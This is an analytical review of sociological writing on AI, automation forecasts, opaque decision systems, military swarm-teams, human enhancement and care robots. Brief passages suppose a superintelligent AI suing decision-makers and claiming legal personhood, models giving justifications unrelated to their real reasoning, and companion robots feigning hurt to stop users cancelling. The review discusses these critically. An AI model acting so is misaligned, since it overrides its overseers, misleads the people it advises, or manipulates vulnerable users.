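In October 2017 the British government published the *Made Smarter Review*, a report on how industry could profit from AI, robotics and related technologies. Morgan criticises it in his chapter, "Stupid Ways of Working Smart?", and in a companion article. The Review's headline forecast was a net gain of 175,000 jobs. New technology would displace 295,000, growth would create 370,000, and entirely new kinds of work would add another 100,000. It also forecast £7.5 billion in new revenue and £10 billion in savings.

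The companion article, Morgan's *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?* (2019), looks at who produced these figures and why readers trusted them. The Review's leaders were sixteen senior corporate executives, two university vice-chancellors, an entrepreneur in residence and the head of the CBI, the British employers' organisation. None was a trade unionist. An appendix describes the results as reasonable because the same research groups, including the Boston Consulting Group, had reached similar ones for other countries, and because participants in industry workshops tended to agree. Morgan replies that these people had all read the same few reports. Consultancies write such reports partly to attract clients, and the clients then serve as the experts who confirm them. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but he is right that their agreement is not independent evidence.

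Morgan has a similar objection to the gloomier forecasts. The best known is by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk from automation. They gave experts descriptions of 70 occupations and asked, yes or no, whether technology could do the main tasks. They then trained an algorithm to reproduce the experts' answers and applied it to all 702 occupations. The Bank of England used the same approach in 2015 and put 35 per cent of British employment at high risk. The percentages are extrapolated from guesses about 70 occupations rather than measured, and later researchers mostly adjusted the method without asking whether it was realistic.

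Morgan objects mainly to the political effect of such numbers. Nobody in this literature defends technological determinism, but readers still come away with the message that the future is coming and they had better get used to it. Al-Amoudi and Lazega add that the Review moves from speculation to the claim that there is no alternative to automating quickly, because other countries will. If every government reasons like this, they could start a race to the bottom. Nobody discusses what the technology is for. John Maynard Keynes expected technology to make a fifteen-hour week possible, and Morgan distinguishes a society where machines free most people from having to work from one where machines leave them unable to find work. The first would need new institutions, which Keynes never described.

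An early version of the critique, Leeds Beckett University's *Colonising the Future* (2018), contrasts the Review's enthusiasm with the low number of robots in British factories, about 71 for every 10,000 employees, against 309 in Germany. Much of the best practice the Review praised came from abroad, so the Review was describing an opportunity that British industry had so far missed.

The Review's target date of 2025 has passed, but nobody can check the forecast by counting jobs. It was a best case, which assumed that firms and ministers would follow the Review's recommendations. Its defenders could blame any shortfall on a lack of investment, and any new jobs might have other causes. Frey and Osborne's figure is just as hard to refute. They estimated which jobs machines could do, and employers may keep people in such jobs for years because replacing them is expensive or unpopular. Total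 employment can also rise while many occupations shrink. Morgan cites the consultancy Deloitte, which found that British employment grew by 3 million between 2001 and 2016 although it fell in 160 of 366 occupations.

Morgan was right to call the future of work fundamentally uncertain, and his own article is evidence of this. He lists the kinds of work the literature considered exposed, from shops, warehouses and driving to copy-editing and tuition. The list does not include computer programming, and the Review expected its entirely new occupations mainly in IT and research, yet language models now write a great deal of software. His claim that forecasts make the public passive is harder to assess. He cites surveys in which people say they feel unprepared for new technology, but they might feel that way even if they had never heard a forecast.

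### Moral argument in health policy

In a chapter on public health, Al-Amoudi and John Latsis ask what happens to people's ability to discuss moral decisions once they rely on AI to make them. The chapter's title calls these AI systems "anormative black boxes". A black box is a device whose workings users cannot inspect, and "anormative" suggests that it has no moral standards of its own.

Suppose a program ranks patients for a scarce treatment and a doctor finds the ranking unjust. If the hospital followed a written rule, the doctor could object that the rule gives too much weight to age. But if nobody can explain the ranking, the doctor can't object to a particular step and has only a personal judgement to set against a number. People in such a hospital could give up moral argument even if nobody forbids it.

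Al-Amoudi (2023), in *The politics of post-human technologies*, calls this a "techno-totalitarian slide". He recalls that he and Latsis proposed watchdogs, think tanks and discussion forums, stronger legal protection for people who refuse to share their data, and procedures for cases in which a machine's classification contradicts a person's judgement. The procedures are the most useful of these proposals, because they would require a hospital to decide in advance who may overrule the program and on what grounds.

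The argument is strongest against systems that produce only a score. Language models can give reasons, and a doctor can dispute them. But this helps only if those reasons produced the answer, and a model can give a plausible justification that had little to do with how it reached the answer. Committees of officials have also made rationing decisions behind closed doors, and a program that forces a health service to state its priorities might start an argument that the committees had avoided.

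Al-Amoudi asked ChatGPT what post-human technologies were, whether virtual reality was one of them, and what the fuss was about. He complained that it did not reconsider its views in response to his questions, that it repeated common opinions without separating sound arguments from superficial ones, and that it failed to mention the companies that make these technologies and sometimes impose them. Three questions to an early chatbot are a weak test, and later models are much better at changing an answer when someone objects. His second complaint still matters for health policy. If officials everywhere consult the same few systems, they may all receive the same conventional advice, and fewer people will defend an unusual but correct argument.

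### Soldiers in a swarm

In *Swarm-Teams With Digital Exoskeleton*, Lazega studies the military, the most hierarchical organisation in the volume, and describes how it uses digital technology to make soldiers' work on the ground more routine. Planners borrow mathematical models of animal swarms and picture war as a fight between small, self-organising teams that combine into battalions and adapt to events almost like an organism. AI analyses battlefield data in real time, including data on the soldiers' own social networks, and helps commanders steer the teams.

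A swarm has no commander, but soldiers modelled on one can still be controlled remotely because, Lazega explains, they organise themselves only within limits that the system sets. As Al-Amoudi and Lazega describe it, the system gives all of them the same mental map, anticipates their response to the enemy, manipulates their emotions, suggests what to do and prevents improvisation. This breaks up what Lazega calls oppositional solidarity, the trust among people of low rank that lets them discuss an order and, if necessary, resist it. The equipment is an exoskeleton that strengthens soldiers, but it also restricts them, and Lazega calls it a "digital straightjacket".

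Lazega expects civilian organisations to copy the model later, as they have copied other military inventions. In 2023 Al-Amoudi, citing Lazega's research, reported that monitoring with AI and big data was already shrinking the pockets of collegiality in which lower-ranked employees discuss their superiors' instructions. He connects this with Hannah Arendt's account of totalitarian regimes, which punished a suspect's friends as well as the suspect, so the friends hurried to denounce him. Arendt thought that this works only where solidarity is already weak, and that it weakens solidarity further.

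The mechanism is plausible, and it is more precise than Donati's. But Lazega describes what the military is trying to do, and commanders have often planned for more control than they got. The argument is weaker still when extended to civilian life. An employer cannot confine workers to one network as an army might confine soldiers on a battlefield, and couriers can use the same phones that direct their work to complain to one another in a private group. To support the wider claim, researchers would have to show that workers challenge their managers less often in closely monitored workplaces than in similar workplaces with less monitoring. They would also need to rule out fear of losing one's job as the cause, since it kept workers quiet long before AI.

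### Records of what people ask

Lazega's chapter in the third volume, *Perplexity Logs*, turns from orders to advice and compares asking an AI with asking a colleague. People at work have to judge whom it is appropriate to ask, based on rank, existing relationships and workplace customs. Asking a colleague may reveal ignorance or leave the asker owing a favour, while asking an AI avoids most of that embarrassment but leaves a record. Lazega calls the record of all the queries an AI receives from anyone a "perplexity log", and he thinks that those who hold such logs are likely to use them for "epistemic domination", or power through knowledge.

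He published this in 2021, before chatbots became popular, and he was right about the habit. People now ask an AI questions they would once have taken to a colleague, a doctor or a friend. He was also right that there would be records, since the popular services save conversations so users can return to them. However, several competing companies hold these records, so no single log covers everybody.

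"Domination" is too vague to test. A company might use old conversations to improve its model, sell advertising, steer people's opinions or help the police, and these uses call for different evidence and laws. Saving a conversation does not by itself amount to any of them. Lazega's idea is most convincing inside a workplace, where it connects with his argument about soldiers. An employee who suspects that an instruction is illegal can ask the company's AI system about it, but the employer may be able to read the question. A colleague might have kept the conversation private, and if the colleague shared the suspicion, the two could have gone to the manager together.

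## Human enhancement and care by machines

Lazega fears that employers will weaken solidarity by monitoring their workers. In "Why Should Enhanced and Unenhanced Humans Care for Each Other?", a chapter in the third volume, Ismael Al-Amoudi and Gazi Islam consider a different threat. They imagine a world in which many people, but not all, have powers beyond those of anyone alive now. Each group would be tempted to stop caring for the other, but Al-Amoudi and Islam argue that solidarity could survive because both would still have reasons to care.

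People whose enhancements kept them healthy might object to paying for hospitals they never used, and the unenhanced might decide that the enhanced could look after themselves. *Is Human Enhancement a Threat to Solidarity?* (ter Meulen, 2017) reports that ethicists already worry that enhancement will increase competition and divide society in this way. Differences in wealth alone can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Social Care in Aging Societies* (Morgan, 2021) notes that in 2016 care home residents who paid their own fees were charged on average 41 per cent more than local authorities paid. Some care companies then gave up their public contracts to concentrate on private payers.

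Morgan's chapter also suggests why solidarity might last. People of all ages need support, and being ready to give and accept it has always been part of human life. Even enhanced adults were once children and may still have accidents. But this reason weakens as enhancements improve, and someone sure of never needing the unenhanced would have to care about them for their own sake. Routledge's description of Carrigan and Porpora's volume gives a moral reason, that enhancements do not cancel anyone's fundamental human qualities and that all persons are owed a "decent minimum life". That minimum would protect the unenhanced from destitution, but they could still be isolated.

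Maccarini is gloomier. According to Carrigan and Porpora, he fears that people no longer take for granted that humans have a unique standing and a duty to preserve it. If enhancement makes people lose sight of the moral side of being a person in a human body, being or staying human becomes optional. He also thinks the usual political bargaining between freedom and control cannot govern such a deep change. Inequality might then be "engraved in personal ontology", built into what people are as well as what they own, and the obstacles to social mobility could become insurmountable.

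His warning applies best to changes that parents make to their children's genes. A poor adult can return to college but cannot change how they were conceived, and the genetic advantage might pass to the next generation. The warning applies less well to drugs and devices, which people can acquire later in life and which may become cheaper. "Option" also describes the genetic case poorly, because the child did not choose the changes.

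### What makes an enhancement harmful

Archer was much less worried. She called human enhancement "anything but new" and traced it back to pastoralism, which made people taller and stronger by improving their diet. She saw pacemakers and artificial limbs as a continuation of this process, so she thought humans had been hybrids throughout recorded history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) likewise begins with spectacles, fitness routines and music lessons, which seem to raise no philosophical problem, before introducing disputes about medicine, parenthood, sport and war.

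Archer's remark rebuts the idea that an enhancement is harmful because it is artificial or changes the body, but it does not rebut Maccarini's argument. Well-fed children also grew taller than hungry ones, but people could share food with their neighbours, which they cannot do with an edited gene.

Al-Amoudi looks for the harm of enhancement in people's relations. In the title of his chapter in Archer and Maccarini's volume, he asks when enhancements alienate people from self, others, society and nature. In his article *Are post-human technologies dehumanizing?* (2022), he complains that philosophers have said little about whether technologies that enhance valuable human powers can also dehumanise. His 2023 essay explains that enhancements differ from other technologies because they are bound up with the bodies and minds of the people who carry them, so they change a person's nature while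 adding to their powers.

Two of his examples show how the four relations could be used as a test. A thought-controlled bionic arm and a microchip under a prisoner's skin are both artificial implants, but the arm lets its owner hold a child or do a job, whereas the chip collects data for somebody else. The test is harder to apply when improving one relation damages another. Suppose a pill lets a nurse work all night without feeling tired. It may help her patients, but she can no longer tell when she is exhausted, and her manager may begin to expect the same of her colleagues.

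The test therefore cannot sort devices into harmful and harmless ones. A pill that is harmless when the nurse takes it once, by choice, could be harmful if she had to take it to keep her job. She does not need a theory of human nature to complain that she can no longer tell when she needs to sleep. Her complaint therefore stands even though a transhumanist might object that alienation presupposes a true human nature from which people can become estranged.

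### From "who" to "what" will care for us

Most people will need care in old age long before anyone offers them genetic enhancement. Morgan argues that they will increasingly ask what will care for them, as well as who. He distinguishes two growing needs, companionship and help with tasks, and uses Britain to show why there may be too few people to meet them. In 2016 the country had 285 people aged 65 or over for every 1,000 of working age, and by 2040 it may have almost 500. Researchers he cites projected that women then in their fifties would, on average, need some help for the last 12.5 years of their lives and a great deal of help for 2.7 of those years. About eight million people lived alone in 2019.

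Social care was already short of workers, with about 90,000 vacancies in 2018, and a think tank warned of 350,000 by 2028. In England, 5.4 million people, most of them women, provided unpaid care at the time of the 2011 census. Low pay caused part of the shortage, as many paid carers earned the minimum wage and left for jobs in shops. In *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues describe the same contradiction in the United States, where more old people need care but care workers are underpaid. Technology appeals to worried families, understaffed care homes and the companies that sell it. Better wages would be another answer, though Morgan doubts that even generous funding would attract enough workers.

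Morgan's first example of care by machines is the "alert home". Sensors learn a resident's routine and call for help if she falls or stops moving, while equipment in the bathroom checks for signs of illness. The "friendly home" also talks to her. If she has dementia, the taps might tell her which way to turn them, and a voice with its own name might remind her that she always hates a certain chore but feels better afterwards. The Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) reports that British care services already use voice assistants. The government promised £250 million for a health service AI laboratory whose work was to include social care, but later cut the sum to £139 million.

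The friendly home might at first only remind people to do things, but later give them orders. Morgan imagines a man who has to leave his wife, who has advanced Alzheimer's disease, at home. He might want the system to keep the front door locked until he returns. If he died, she might stay there under the system's care because she had signed a living will before her illness became severe. British hospitals and care homes use formal safeguards when they stop a patient from leaving, and the AI might need similar powers. Morgan thinks this could lead lawmakers to make the AI an electronic person, even if it was not conscious. He asks whether the woman would then be the ward of the AI or of the corporation that owned it, which is the problem Archer saw in electronic personhood.

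### Performing care and caring

In *Artificial Intelligence*, his chapter for the fourth volume, Morgan (2021) distinguishes performing care from caring. Anyone can perform the tasks, and a machine could do them all without feeling anything, but to care is to have certain feelings and motives, usually within a lasting relationship. Someone who does the work purely as a transaction is therefore simulating care. Morgan does not think this describes most paid carers, because few people would choose such badly paid work if they did not care.

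This difference may not matter much to someone who needs help using the toilet and would rather no person saw them. But Morgan argues in the earlier chapter that people's love for one another already includes what they expect to do for one another later. A son who never has to think about washing his father may relate to him differently years before the father needs washing. Morgan is right to leave open whether machines would make relations more impersonal, since the son might be a better companion if he were less tired from lifting.

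Technology companies have an interest in blurring the distinction. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (2026) warns that these companies increasingly use the language of care and are defining care before the care community does. It was published in the summer when the Casey Commission was due to consult people in England about what adult social care is for and whose job it should be.

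### Simulated weakness, fear and pain

Morgan argues that because a companion robot's purpose is to affect how a person feels, its designers might deliberately make it imperfect, whereas engineers usually want machines to be efficient and robust. People might identify with a robot that makes harmless slips of speech or shows signs of weakness. Fear and pain could also protect it. A robot built never to hurt anyone cannot defend itself, and some people will want to mistreat a thing that looks almost human, but many of them would stop if it yelped or cowered.

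Morgan thinks this could work even on people who know that the robot feels nothing, because people do not simply choose their emotional responses and most dislike causing obvious suffering. Many countries reject the death penalty partly because of what it would reveal about themselves, and he thinks they might forbid cruelty to robots for the same reason. Children who grew up with robots, whom he calls "generation R", might think it rude to ask whether one had real feelings. He suggests that robots with simulated emotions could teach children to be considerate, though he admits that some children might become fascinated with hurting them.

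Sellers could use the same responses. A companion that looked hurt when its owner tried to cancel the subscription would affect her feelings just as a cowering robot does. Someone with dementia might not even know the distress was simulated.

Experiments with chatbots support part of Morgan's forecast. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching online videos. In one study, the benefit recurred over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit, which fits Morgan's view that people respond to how a machine seems.

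Heavy use is more worrying. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), studied 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. Neither team studied robots caring for frail old people, Morgan's main case.

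### Rules for robots that seem to feel

Morgan discusses two attempts to set rules. In 2010 two British research councils brought together experts who drew up five principles of robotics:

- Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
- Robots should comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
- Robots are products, and manufacturers should make them safe and secure.
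- Nobody should use a robot's simulated emotions to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, published 23 broader principles for AI in 2017. The first is that researchers should aim to create beneficial rather than undirected intelligence.

The British group regarded robots as tools, which Morgan finds reasonable for the technology of the time but too narrow for companion robots. Some engineers proposed a screen that would show users what a robot was doing behind its performance. Morgan cites Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou, who report that people struggle to sustain a relationship with something they believe cannot value itself. A robot that kept reminding its owner it was a machine might therefore be a worse companion.

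One of Morgan's solutions is to send the information to a guardian instead of the patient. This would help catch a company that was spying on her, but she would still be deceived. Morgan accepts this because he thinks a deception can manipulate someone without exploiting her. The distinction is sound in principle, but it depends on the guardian noticing when the company's interests differ from the patient's.

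### Why we might need an AI to care about us

In the last part of the chapter, Morgan considers AIs that might become smarter than people in ways nobody can foresee, a possibility he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom suggests making them follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Morgan paraphrases it as "achieve the best a human could hope for". He points out that anyone who wants this wants an AI that cares about people. A care robot needs only to seem friendly, but a superintelligent AI could do great harm if its concern were not real.

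Morgan doubts that designers can guarantee such concern, because new powers may emerge when the parts of a system are reorganised, and the trait its designers most wanted to keep may not survive. An AI's place in society might also change. An AI required to serve human interests within the law might calculate that it could do so best by taking decision-makers to court, and might then claim legal personhood without being aware of anything. Morgan still regards building in concern for humans as the best strategy, but he concludes that people may also have to persuade AIs that humans are worth caring about. He adds that friendship has changed before, since in Britain the word "friend" once referred mainly to relatives.

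Persuasion faces the same difficulty as design. Humans could persuade an AI that they were worthy only if it already cared about worth, and that trait might not survive either. People may not need an AI's friendship anyway. Morgan concedes in a footnote that declarations of human rights do not depend on friendship, and an AI that reliably respected those rights could keep people safe without liking them.

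### Bicycles, cars and care homes

Al-Amoudi's 2023 essay in the journal *Organization* is about the companies that now sell such technologies. He complains that bioethicists mostly discuss what individuals may do, such as whether they may alter their own DNA, while other researchers study large sections of society. Both neglect the businesses that design, market and lobby for post-human technologies and eventually impose them on people. He wants scholars of organisations to study how these businesses gain power and how people resist it. He also asks for research on race, gender, poverty and the environment, because he thinks most of these technologies reflect the imagination of white, middle-class Western men.

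Al-Amoudi takes a standard for better technology from the social critic Ivan Illich. In 1973 Illich called a technology "convivial" if it was limited enough for users to operate in their own interests, and "industrial" if experts, bureaucracies or elites ran it for theirs. By this standard, the bicycle is convivial but the car is not. Al-Amoudi repeats a calculation that the average American drove 10,000 kilometres and worked 1,500 hours to pay for the car, so each hour of work bought about six kilometres, slower than most cyclists travel. The comparison is unfair, because cyclists also pay for their bicycles and cannot carry a sick parent to hospital on them. But he is right that a car's top speed is a poor measure of what it does for people.

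Illich's standard is useful for judging enhancements. Someone with a bionic arm could ask whether she can choose who repairs it, refuse a software update, or keep using it if the manufacturer closes. The standard is harder to apply to the friendly home, because it assumes that users can operate the technology in their own interests. A woman with advanced dementia cannot, so someone else has to operate it for her. Her daughter, the local authority and the company that owns the software may each want something different.
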